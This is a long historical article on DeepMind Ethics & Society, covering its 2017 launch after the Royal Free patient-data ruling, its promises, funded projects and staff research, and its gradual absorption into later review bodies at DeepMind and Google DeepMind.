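# DeepMind Ethics & Society: the 2017 launch, its outside fellows and what became of it

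## What DeepMind promised in October 2017

DeepMind Ethics & Society was a research unit set up to study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced it on 3 October 2017. The unit had eight employees and six unpaid outside advisers, called fellows. Over the following years it disappeared from public view, and DeepMind appears never to have announced its closure. Any judgement on what became of the unit has to start from what the company promised, and some of those promises were specific enough to check.

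### DeepMind and its owner

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and others founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for £400 million (Fortune, 2019). By 2017 the company was best known for AlphaGo, a program that had just beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go. DeepMind depended financially on its owner. Business Insider reported that it lost £164 million in 2016 on turnover of £40 million, which came from projects with Google. For 2017, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gave revenue of £54.4 million and a loss of £302.2 million. Alphabet would therefore, in practice, be paying for an ethics unit at DeepMind.

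DeepMind dealt with the public most directly in hospitals. The division that got it into trouble was DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led and built up to about 100 people.

### The Royal Free affair

DeepMind Health's first product was Streams, a phone app that it built with clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Streams checks test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerts the right clinician. To test it, the Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the arrangement dates from an agreement with Google UK Limited of 30 September 2015. DeepMind did not publicise the work when it began, and New Scientist revealed the scale of the data in 2016.

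The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, opened an investigation that May. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), a press release issued on 3 July 2017, announced that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act and had not adequately told patients how it would use their data. Digital Health gave more detail from the letter that the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, sent to the hospital. She found breaches of four of the Act's eight principles and judged the number of records excessive. Much of her reasoning was that patients who go to an emergency department do not expect a third party to use their files to try out an app, and that people cannot object to a use of their data they don't know about. The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000, but it instead asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking whose terms included a proper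 legal basis for the project, a privacy impact assessment and an audit.

The finding was against the hospital because the hospital controlled the data, while DeepMind only processed it on instruction. Suleyman and King (2017) made that point on the day of the ruling in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, but they also admitted that they had thought of Streams as a tool for doctors and nurses and had neglected patients and the wider public, to whom it was also accountable. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. Since then, they said, DeepMind had signed a fuller contract with the Royal Free, published its contracts with other NHS trusts, held public events, and set up a panel of nine Independent Reviewers for its health business. The audit took until the following summer. One recommendation DeepMind (2018) reported was that the Royal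 Free should formally end a January 2016 memorandum of understanding that no longer matched the work.

Much of the press read the ethics unit as a direct product of this episode. SiliconANGLE, for example, headlined its report *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). DeepMind's own language also supports that reading. In July, Suleyman and King wrote that DeepMind had to "serve society's priorities and not outrun them", and in October the unit's leaders wrote that society's priorities must shape AI.

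According to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), the unit had been in development for 18 months. That means work began in about April 2016, a month before the ICO opened its investigation and well over a year before the ruling. If the figure is right, the ruling can't have been the original reason for the unit. But the figure presumably came from DeepMind, and even if the plan began early, DeepMind's troubles in the summer of 2017 could still have influenced the unit's timing or size.

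### An earlier attempt: the Partnership on AI

DeepMind had already responded publicly to worries about AI in September 2016, when it joined Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in founding the non-profit Partnership on AI. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) presented it as a forum for open discussion and for working out good practice. Fortune (2016) reported that it would have a ten-member board, with a seat for each of the big companies, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. According to DeepMind's annual review, *2017* (2017), the Partnership gained 43 more members and an executive director, Terah Lyons, over the next year. It still exists and marked its tenth year in 2026.

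Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* complained that the Partnership had done little since May 2017 except retweet its own board members. Even an effective group of competitors, which can recommend good practice to all its members, is badly placed to advise one company's engineers from week to week. Microsoft had set up an internal advisory panel on AI ethics, Aether, in July 2017. DeepMind's unit would also be internal, but with a much higher public profile.

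### The launch

Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit jointly. Harding had been a special adviser to Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, and had then worked on public policy for Google in Europe. According to her University of Cambridge biography, she also co-founded the Partnership on AI. Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy. Among DeepMind's founders, Suleyman spoke for the unit in the press.

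Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave the unit "a dual aim". It would help the people who build AI put ethics into practice, and help everyone else foresee what AI would do and steer it towards the general good. They started from the premise that AI applications should stay under "meaningful human control", and presented the unit's research as the way to find out what that requires. The unit would do its own research and fund research elsewhere, drawing on the humanities and social sciences as well as on DeepMind's technical staff.

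The launch post cited as models Julia Angwin's study of racism in the algorithms that criminal courts use, and an examination by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo of the broader effects of AI on social systems. Angwin's study was a journalist's investigation of a product already in use, and it carried weight because she had no stake in the product. The launch post does not commit the unit to examining DeepMind's own systems in that way.

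The research programme had six themes, which press summaries of the time list as privacy, transparency and fairness; economic impact; governance and accountability; managing AI risk, including unintended consequences; morality and values; and other complex challenges. BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* highlighted sample questions, including what new risks arise when different AI systems start to interact with one another and with human institutions, and how people can stay in control. BrainStation also counted nine partner organisations, among them the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, and the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research.

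DeepMind wrote five principles for the unit, with help from the fellows, other academics and civil society groups. Research should:

- serve a social benefit;
- be rigorous and based on evidence;
- be transparent and open;
- be diverse and interdisciplinary;
- be collaborative and inclusive.

These headings are vague, but the commitments under them were firmer. In *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit*, Tom's Hardware reported a commitment to peer review. Science Trends reported that the unit would give grants without restrictions, would not try to influence the results of studies it commissioned, and would disclose any funding it had given to outside researchers it collaborated with.

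On staff, James Vincent, in The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics*, gave the figures that most outlets repeated: eight full-time employees, about 25 within a year, and first publications in early 2018. Who the eight were is less clear. BrainStation called them technologists and Quartz called them researchers, while Science Trends counted only six and gave them backgrounds in ethics, law and philosophy. (The six may be a confusion with the fellows.)

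### Which promises can be checked

Put together, the announcement and the reports of it yield seven commitments that somebody outside the company could at least try to test.

| Promise | What would count as keeping it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grow from eight staff to about 25 | A headcount near 25 by October 2018 | The Verge |
| Start publishing in early 2018 | Research under the unit's name by that spring | The Verge |
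| Publish all research openly | Free access to every study the unit completes | Quartz |
| Submit work to peer review | Papers in reviewed journals or conferences | Tom's Hardware |
| Give unrestricted grants and disclose them | Named recipients and projects; funding declared in joint papers | Science Trends |
| Bring in the public and outside disciplines | Public events; authors and partners from beyond computing | Tom's Hardware |
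| Help DeepMind's technologists put ethics into practice | Guidelines, or a project that changed on the unit's advice | Legassick and Harding |

Some of these promises are easier to test than others. The staffing target is easy to check because it has a number and a date. The promise to publish everything is harder to check, because an outsider can count the published papers but has no way of knowing whether other studies were withheld. The funding promise covers who receives money and for which projects, but nothing in the reported wording obliges DeepMind to publish the amounts. A reader could learn that the company had paid a university department without learning whether the sum was trivial or large enough to make the department careful about criticizing it.

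Helping DeepMind's own technologists is the most important item in the table and the vaguest. Accounts of it differed from the first day. Suleyman described surrounding engineers and researchers with people who could tell them about the consequences of what they were building. SiliconANGLE expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work. But The Verge reported that the unit's researchers would work "in parallel" to the staff who built products and would not help make them. A later page on DeepMind's website, *Safety and Ethics*, described the unit's ethicists and policy researchers as working closely with the AI research team.

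These accounts may all be true. A unit can sit beside the research team, talk to it often and still have no role in products. An engineer surrounded by good advice can also ignore it. The launch post does not give the unit the right to review or stop projects, so on the published terms its influence over DeepMind would depend on whether people chose to follow its advice.

### The reception

An Agence France-Presse report in The Jakarta Post, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), presented the launch as the technology industry's latest attempt to calm fears about AI. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) said the launch would help repair the company's image after the Royal Free ruling. The Register was ruder. The headline of its *DeepMind now has an ethics unit* went on to suggest that one might have helped when the company "ate"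 1.6 million patients' details.

Quartz's more substantial complaint was that DeepMind was opening one ethics body to public view while another, the internal board that Google had agreed to when it bought the company, stayed secret. Suleyman told Wired UK that the internal board dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away. That explains why the two bodies were separate, but if the board covered the distant future, the Independent Reviewers covered health and the unit covered society at large, then no body with a public remit was clearly responsible for the work DeepMind was doing for Google at the time, the source of its revenue. Quartz saw no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

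Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch questioned the unit's funding. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) summarised her argument that a company that stands to profit from AI was paying for research into AI ethics without explaining how that research would stay impartial. The rules on grants partly address this, since a university with an unrestricted grant can publish what it likes, but they don't resolve the concern about the unit's own staff, whose salaries DeepMind paid.

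The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, raised the same worry about independence in a blog post in the days after the launch, *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (the Council's website now dates it 2023). The Council expected the unit to be an important source of knowledge, but objected that a unit inside DeepMind, itself part of Google, could not have the independence that public confidence needs. At a fringe meeting of the Conservative Party conference that same week, Antony Walker of the industry group techUK had suggested an institution for data and AI modelled on the Council. The Council's objection seems the fairest of the early criticisms because it doesn't depend on anybody's bad faith; the unit could do honest and useful research and still be the wrong body to vouch for DeepMind.

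Suleyman expected people to ask, "Isn't this just in-housing", meaning that DeepMind was putting its potential critics on the payroll. Science Trends quoted him as saying that he respected the scepticism, that the usual critics would have "the same old concerns, which I also have", and that DeepMind would need to be "a little bit resilient" to them. He conceded the worry but offered nothing to address it, such as an outside body with the power to inspect the unit's work. He added that in a year he might look back and find things that were not right, as he had with the health reviewers. DeepMind had also given itself a year to bring the unit to 25 staff.

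## What the unit published and paid for

DeepMind had said the unit would begin publishing in early 2018. A report came out late that spring, but another organisation wrote it and credited the unit only in the acknowledgements. This was typical, as outside bodies ran the public events, university academics did the research DeepMind's grants paid for, and DeepMind's staff published their ethics papers under the company's name.

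### The citizens' jury

The public project with the clearest link to the unit is the Forum for Ethical AI, which the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA) ran in 2018. The RSA is a charity that had recently run a citizens' council on economics. In the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard thanked "DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme" and Brittany Smith of DeepMind for their support. In the final report, in October 2019, the RSA thanked DeepMind but did not name the unit.

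The Forum's main event was a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to reflect the population, which hears experts over several days and answers a set question. The question was "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" These are computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or business, with or without AI. According to the RSA's final report, *Democratising decisions about technology*, a market research company recruited 29 people from across England and Wales, with roughly equal numbers who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology. Between 25 and 29 of them took part at each stage. They met over four days in May, June and October 2018, questioned 24 expert witnesses, and received £355 each if they came to everything. The RSA also held two workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, because it thought a roughly representative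 jury would drown out their experience.

Before the jury met, YouGov surveyed 2,074 UK adults online on 16 and 17 April. Only 32% knew that automated decision systems used AI. Just 14% were familiar with such systems in the workplace and 9% in criminal justice, yet 60% opposed their use in each area. Most opponents must therefore have just learned about these uses from the questionnaire, which is a decent argument for holding a jury as well.

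Asked for their two main worries, 61% of respondents chose AI's lack of empathy and 31% chose the way it reduces people's responsibility for decisions. A right to an explanation of the organisation's process would increase support, according to 36%, while 20% said the same of using the technology only if a layperson could understand it. Balaram and colleagues inferred that people want to know how an organisation decides more than how its software works. That may be so, but the two options are hard to compare because the first gives people a new right and the second would ban some systems altogether.

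The jurors were fairly open to the technology. They broadly supported its use in the NHS, which they trusted, though they worried that insurers might get hold of the data. They could also accept software that helped decide pay rises and promotions. They trusted the police much less, and wanted a human to oversee any significant decision. Their conditions included independent audits, a legal duty to explain particular decisions, and a right of appeal. They also wanted organisations to collect no more data than they needed and to share it only in anonymous form.

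The Royal Free's original arrangement with DeepMind, which covered more identifiable records than the Information Commissioner thought justified, would have failed those last two conditions. (An app that alerts a doctor about a particular patient can't run on anonymous records, but testing one perhaps can.)

The jury's brief was narrower than its question, in which "if any" implies that jurors could have rejected these systems outright. Balaram and colleagues wrote beforehand that the jury would not consider whether organisations should use them, only what bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office could do to keep them transparent, fair and accountable. A brief like that was likely to produce a list of safeguards. RSA staff summarised the discussions and wrote the report, although the jurors approved the summaries. The RSA itself suggested that future jurors might keep their own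 records.

Accounts of DeepMind's part in the project vary. In its first announcement, the RSA said that it and DeepMind would "co-produce" a series of events, including several juries on criminal justice and democratic debate. It held only one jury, with case studies on recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. The jury did not cover democratic debate, the topic closest to Google's search and video businesses. The RSA says it chose automated decisions as the topic in consultation with its advisory group, and there is no sign that DeepMind asked for the change.

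Singh (2019), who led the RSA's work on technology, wrote that the RSA created the jury "in partnership with" DeepMind. According to the RSA's final report, DeepMind commissioned and funded the jury but had "no role in the process of devising or delivering" it. The report's account is more precise and probably more reliable, and "partnership" may mean little more than money and an agreed subject. Still, by paying for a jury on automated decisions in general, DeepMind avoided paying for one on its own products.

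Balaram and colleagues explained that institutions with influence usually respond "directly and publicly" to a jury's conclusions, and the RSA warned that ignoring them could damage public trust. DeepMind was the obvious company to respond first. The RSA mentions a DeepMind blog post about the project but links only to the blog's front page, and DeepMind does not appear to have committed to any of the jurors' conditions. The RSA continued the work in a project with NHSX, the health service's technology unit, on how the health and care system buys AI.

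### Talks and roundtables

The day after the unit's launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of science, announced a public lecture series with DeepMind. The two organisations must have agreed on the series before the launch. The lectures were for an audience that knew very little about machine learning. In the Society's research, only one person in ten recognised the term.

According to the Royal Society (2018), Hassabis would open the series, "You and AI", on 30 April 2018 with a talk on the history and frontiers of the field. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy would follow on 3 May with experts from Microsoft, Apple and universities, and later events would cover AI's effects on work and how to share its benefits. The Centre for Human Genetics' *Watch Prof Peter Donnelly speak at Royal Society AI event* (2018) records that the physicist Brian Cox chaired a panel discussion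 in the series.

It seems fair to count the talks as the unit's work, although the Royal Society credited DeepMind and not the unit. DeepMind lists the series under "Ethics & Society" on its website, and Hassabis said he wanted people to "anticipate and direct" AI's impacts together, which is almost word for word one of the unit's founding aims. The talks could help listeners understand AI, but they gave listeners no real way to influence what DeepMind did.

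Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, held three half-day roundtables with DeepMind between September and November 2018. Only their subject and dates link them to the unit. The participants, who included academics, AI scientists, business leaders and people who run public consultations, met to work out how to involve the public in decisions about AI in public services. Involve's *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that the participants struggled to agree on what such engagement was for or how to do it. Some wanted to discuss whether a person should get an explanation of a decision, while others wanted to discuss the capitalist system in which companies develop AI.

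Their practical advice was better. They recommended asking the public about specific uses, such as credit scores or facial recognition, because conversations about "AI" in general soon lose focus. They also wanted someone to map where government already uses AI, and organisers to decide in advance who would act on the results.

Involve described earlier exercises, including the RSA's, as "one off moments" that could have only limited impact on policy. It published this frank assessment in a joint project with DeepMind, which had paid for the RSA's jury. The RSA's later work with NHSX is a partial counterexample, but Involve seems to have been right as far as DeepMind was concerned.

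### Money for universities

Under the same "Ethics & Society" heading, DeepMind also says it has given "unrestricted financial grants to several universities", but it doesn't name the universities or give amounts there. The best-documented grant went to Oxford, where the legal scholar Sandra Wachter led a project on whether and how organisations could explain automated decisions to the people affected. The Oxford Internet Institute's page for the project, *Explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decision-making in Europe*, lists DeepMind Technologies Limited as the funder from January 2018 to January 2019, also without an amount. Oxford also named DeepMind among Wachter's funders in *Increasing Transparency in and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a case study for REF 2021, Britain's national research assessment. The case study gives the value of two grants, about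 £13.8 million and £294,000, but not of DeepMind's funding.

Another recipient was the AI Now Institute in New York, co-founded by Kate Crawford, whose work the unit's launch post had cited. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, lists DeepMind among the institute's past funders. The institute now refuses money from companies whose products and practices it examines, and says its current funding comes from foundations.

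In June 2019 the New Statesman magazine published *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019), the result of a two-month investigation into this kind of funding. Williams used freedom of information laws to show that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google over five years. Much of that paid for technical research, so the figure is a poor measure of DeepMind's spending on ethics.

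Williams identified two papers on algorithmic accountability that Wachter and her colleague Brent Mittelstadt had published since January 2018 without acknowledging DeepMind's funding. When Williams asked the Oxford Internet Institute for papers that did acknowledge Google or DeepMind, it provided four, all written or published in April 2019 or later. Other academics told Williams that authors would normally disclose company funding related to a paper's subject.

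Oxford replied that its researchers' publications "will always acknowledge" the source of their funding, which seems inconsistent with the two papers. The institute added that outside money did not compromise its research and that it listed its corporate supporters on its website. It also said that Wachter and Mittelstadt's recent papers acknowledged DeepMind while criticising the industry and calling for stricter regulation. DeepMind said it was proud to have supported Oxford through several "unrestricted donations".

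DeepMind looks better here than Oxford does. It had promised to disclose its funding of outside researchers it worked with, and Williams found a page on its website that named the Oxford project. The missing acknowledgements were the authors' responsibility. Williams does not give the titles of the two papers, so the work in them may also have predated the grant. DeepMind did not disclose the amount, but it had never clearly promised to. "Unrestricted" is a slightly odd description of money for a named, year-long project, but presumably it meant that DeepMind had no say over the findings.

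Williams mentions a January 2017 article that bears on whether the money influenced the researchers' conclusions. In it, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They published it a year before DeepMind's grant began, and although a technology company might well have liked the conclusion, they were pointing out a gap in the law. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to create such a right, but these later failed. European regulators closed a related loophole that let a company escape the rules by adding a token human to an automated process.

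Critics have a better case with Wachter's later work. A company can influence a field without changing anyone's conclusions, by funding the questions whose answers it can use. With Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, Wachter developed "counterfactual explanations", which tell people what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they earn £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. This helps the applicant, but it also suits the bank, which can keep its model secret. Google built the method into a tool for developers in September 2018 and later into its cloud services. Still, a good idea can suit everybody, and REF 2021 does not tie DeepMind's grant to the paper on counterfactual explanations or to any other.

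Lina Dencik of Cardiff University made a point similar to Williams's, saying that corporate grants create dependency when academics are under so much pressure to find outside money. An unrestricted grant doesn't solve that problem, because the recipient may still want another one.

### Research by DeepMind's staff

The papers by DeepMind's staff are the most substantial work in this area and the hardest to credit to the unit, so they are most safely described as DeepMind research on the unit's themes. The main ones are by Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac on fairness (2019), Iason Gabriel on the values AI should follow (2020), and Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and Isaac on colonialism and AI (2020). Png was at Oxford, and the others gave their affiliation as DeepMind. DeepMind introduced Verity Harding as co-lead of the unit in the notes to *The Podcast* (2019), but Chiappa and Isaac simply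 as research scientists. That doesn't prove that they worked outside the unit. Of the three lead authors, Gabriel, a political philosopher, seems the most likely to have been a member. Mohamed had been doing machine-learning research at DeepMind for years before the unit existed.

Chiappa and Isaac started from a problem with statistical tests of fairness, which compare outcomes between groups without accounting for what causes any difference. They illustrated the problem with university admissions. Suppose two colleges, Ashby and Barton, each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified.

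| College and department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby, engineering | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Ashby, English | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| **Ashby, total** | **52 of 100** | **28 of 100** |
| Barton, engineering | 26 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Barton, English | 26 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| **Barton, total** | **52 of 100** | **28 of 100** |

The totals are identical, so a test of overall admission rates alone can't distinguish the colleges. But Ashby's engineering department admits 60% of men and 60% of women, and its English department admits 20% of each. We can find the direct effect of being a woman by keeping the women's applications where they are and applying the men's admission rates. At Ashby, 60% of 20 plus 20% of 80 is 28, so the women's total doesn't change. At Barton, 52% of 50 plus 52% of 50 is 52, and the whole gap disappears. Barton, unlike Ashby, treats women worse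 than men with the same qualifications who apply to the same department.

Ashby may still be unfair. Its gap arises because gender influences which department people apply to, and the department influences their chance of admission. If women freely prefer English, and English is short of places for unrelated reasons, many people would accept the result. If schools steer girls away from engineering, or the college keeps English small because women apply there, most would not. Chiappa and Isaac drew such paths of influence as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what and probabilities show how strongly. A developer can then try to remove the influence of the unfair paths while keeping the others.

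The method requires a correct diagram, which is hard to draw when important causes are missing from the data. Someone must also decide which paths in the diagram are unfair, and defend that moral judgement. Chiappa and Isaac applied the same reasoning to COMPAS, another company's American tool for predicting reoffending, which Julia Angwin had investigated and the unit's launch post had cited. They argued that the competing statistical tests in the COMPAS dispute could mislead anyone who had not first asked how unfairness got into the data.

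Gabriel asked which values an AI system should follow when people disagree about morality. An AI could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and Gabriel showed that these can differ. For example, someone may instruct a system to do something that they would regret or that would hurt others. Gabriel thought the aim should be to find principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, and that it was a mistake to look for the one true moral theory and build it in. One way to find such principles is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold in society.

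In 2020 this was mostly theory, since no company yet sold a general-purpose chatbot to a mass market. Three years later, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and others at DeepMind tested the veil of ignorance in experiments. Participants who did not know their position in a group were more likely to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off member.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac were the most critical of the industry. They argued that AI companies can repeat colonial patterns, for example by relying on badly paid workers in poorer countries to label data, or by testing systems where legal protections are weak. Their examples included Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before its better-known campaigns in the West. Their proposed remedies included a two-way exchange in which technologists learn from the communities they affect.

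Isaac, Gabriel and Mohamed returned to that idea in a 2022 paper on public participation in AI, with Abeba Birhane as lead author. They supported participation but warned that companies could use it to legitimise decisions they had already made, and that consulting people is a poor substitute for giving them power over the outcome.

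## How the unit disappeared from view

By the time Birhane and her co-authors published that warning in 2022, the unit had disappeared from public view. Legassick and Harding's launch post is still online with no note about what happened afterwards, so anyone dating the unit's end has to rely on an archived page, job advertisements and staff biographies. Some dates are firm in these sources, but others can only be guessed.

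| Date | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepMind still names Harding as the unit's co-lead | Documented |
| August 2019 | Suleyman goes on leave | Documented |
| December 2019 | Suleyman moves to Google | Documented |
| Between 2019 and 2023 | Several teams take over the unit's work | Inferred from biographies and job advertisements |
| September 2022 | DeepMind describes a committee that reviews its projects | Documented |
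| About 2023 | Harding leaves, after a secondment to Cambridge | Secondment documented, year of departure inferred |
| Unknown | Legassick leaves | Inferred from his absence from later accounts |
| April 2023 | DeepMind merges with Google Brain | Documented |
| April 2024 | Google moves some Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind | Documented |
| September 2026 | Google moves a team of about 90 out of Google DeepMind | Plan documented, completion inferred |

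### The last signs of the unit

The clearest statement that the unit has ended is in Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in a directory of technology projects with a civic purpose. It lists the unit as "put to rest". The editors added the entry in February 2022 and last changed it in July 2026. They give no date or reason for the closure and put the unit's start in 2018, a year late, so the entry is weak evidence on its own.

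The directory's link leads to a copy of the unit's web page that the Internet Archive saved on 1 August 2019. The archive saves pages at irregular intervals, so this date doesn't show when DeepMind took the page down. The directory's description of the unit is word for word the sentence that heads DeepMind's later "Safety and Ethics" page, so the unit's old address may already have led there when somebody wrote the entry.

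The unit still had a leader in 2019, when DeepMind's podcast notes for *AI for everyone* named Harding as co-lead and listed the unit among suggestions for further reading. The other co-lead was presumably still Legassick.

DeepMind's "Safety and Ethics" page mentions citizens' juries, so it must date from after the RSA's jury. The page reduced the unit to a heading below technical safety. The company wrote that it "created" the unit, then moved on to "our team of ethicists and policy researchers". It did not mention the fellows.

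It is unknown whether the unit ever grew from eight staff to its target of 25, and DeepMind appears never to have published another headcount. DeepMind had publicised the target and would probably have publicised meeting it, so the lack of a later figure is weak evidence that the unit fell short. It could equally mean that DeepMind had already begun to spread the work across other teams and no longer had one unit to count.

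### The people who ran it

Suleyman, who had spoken for the unit at its launch, went on leave in August 2019. Mind Matters' *Confirmed*, which drew on a Forbes report, explained that he was stepping back "after ten hectic years". A year earlier he had written in Wired that the study of AI's safety and social effects would become one of the most pressing fields of research. Google had meanwhile decided to absorb DeepMind Health, the other group he had built.

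Suleyman didn't return to DeepMind after his leave. In December 2019 he moved to Google, where he worked on AI products and policy, and in January 2022 he left for the venture capital firm Greylock. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* recalled staff complaints about an aggressive management style and his struggles to ensure that Google used DeepMind's AI ethically. None of these accounts connects his leave with the unit. But the unit had no power to stop a project, so it depended heavily on the support of senior people, and it had just lost the founder who had supported it publicly. His departure probably made the unit easier to break up, even if nobody intended that.

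Harding stayed longer. One undated University of Cambridge biography describes her as on secondment from DeepMind, where she had been global head of the "Policy and Partnerships team". It describes the team as a research and engagement unit that she founded to explore the "real-world impacts" of AI so that it works for the benefit of all. The 2017 launch post described Ethics & Society in almost the same words, so Policy and Partnerships was probably either the old unit under a new name or a larger team that had absorbed it.

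She became an affiliated researcher at Cambridge in 2022. A Cambridge biography written shortly before her book came out in March 2024 refers to her decade at Alphabet in the past tense. She joined Google in 2013, so she must have left in about 2023. Her current Cambridge biography credits her with co-founding DeepMind's "policy, ethics and socio-technical teams". (Socio-technical research studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it.) People tend to overstate their past roles, but the change from one unit in 2017 to several teams fits the other evidence.

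Legassick does not appear in DeepMind's later accounts of its ethics work, and no public source seems to give the date he left.

### A narrower meaning for the name

At some point DeepMind began using the name "Ethics & Society" for a different kind of work. In an undated job advertisement, *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, the company sought someone to work with its life sciences teams and consider the "downstream implications" of their research. The bioethicist would review the literature, interview experts, draw up guidelines and recommend ways to reduce risks. These recommendations were "primarily to guide our teams".

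This closely matches the first of the unit's two founding aims, helping technologists put ethics into practice. The unit's original researchers were to work in parallel with product staff, whereas the bioethicist would join particular research projects from the start. The second aim, helping society foresee and steer AI, had nearly disappeared. The bioethicist would talk to outsiders, but largely so that those outsiders could advise on DeepMind's work and "help validate" it.

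Another team handled research. DeepMind's *Ethics Research Scientist*, also undated, advertised a post on an "Ethics Research Team" for someone with a doctorate in a field such as moral philosophy or human-computer interaction. The duties included peer-reviewed papers, which the unit had promised at its launch, and help with ethics training and internal reviews. They also included case studies and analyses "primarily for internal use". If the unit's promise to publish all its research still applied to this team, those case studies were an exception.

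Both advertisements name DeepMind as the employer, which suggests that they date from before the merger of April 2023. They may come from different years, and so may not describe the same structure. But together with Harding's biographies, they suggest that by the early 2020s three teams were doing the work DeepMind had launched a single unit to do, with one advising on projects, another writing papers and a third dealing with governments and partners.

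### How a review worked

The best public account of ethics review inside DeepMind is *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, September 2022), which describes how the company decided to publish AlphaFold, its best-known scientific system. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which biologists otherwise have to work out through slow and expensive experiments.

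The Institutional Review Committee was in charge and met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its members rotated and included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that a team change or slow its work, or say that a project needed outside advice. They judged projects against DeepMind's Operating Principles, which ruled out weapons, surveillance technologies and anything likely to cause overall harm.

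The AlphaFold review began as DeepMind prepared for CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures. Before the 2020 contest, the company realised its system might solve the problem, and it started to ask what biologists could do with the results, what might go wrong, and how to share them. It lacked the expertise to answer all these questions, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

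The first issue was that somebody might use protein structures to cause harm, a worry that had made DeepMind cautious at the start. The specialists thought AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because so many practical obstacles would remain, but that future systems would need their own assessment. Many argued strongly for free and widespread access.

On the second issue, DeepMind had considered leaving out the parts of AlphaFold's predictions with low confidence scores, but experimental biologists persuaded it to keep them and label them clearly. A low score can itself be informative, for example because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape.

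The specialists also warned that a free tool could widen the gap between rich and poor fields of research, since a laboratory studying a neglected tropical disease may lack the staff to use it. They urged DeepMind to offer such groups direct help.

The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with the code, an online notebook where anyone could run a prediction, and a free database built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body. The database first covered every protein in the human body and by 2022 held over 200 million structures. DeepMind also partnered with groups such as the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which was working on Chagas disease. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no misuse so far.

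This is solid evidence that ethics review at DeepMind could affect a release, and it is about as close as the public record comes to a project that changed on ethical advice. It was also a very easy case, because the outside specialists and many biologists favoured publication and nobody at Google had to give up a profitable product. The account does not name a project that the committee stopped. It also does not mention the unit, although ethicists sat on the committee and the bioethicist's duties in the advertisement closely match the work that the AlphaFold review required.

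### Inside Google DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In his note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis promised "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. He said repeatedly that the new organisation would build AI responsibly. He also announced a new Scientific Board to oversee research, but no equivalent for ethics.

The review work continued. Google DeepMind's main internal review body became the Responsibility and Safety Council, which assesses research and projects against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, who had co-written the AlphaFold account, co-chaired it. The Council appears to be the Institutional Review Committee under a new name, though this is an inference from its duties and Ibrahim's role in both. A second body, the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder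 Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

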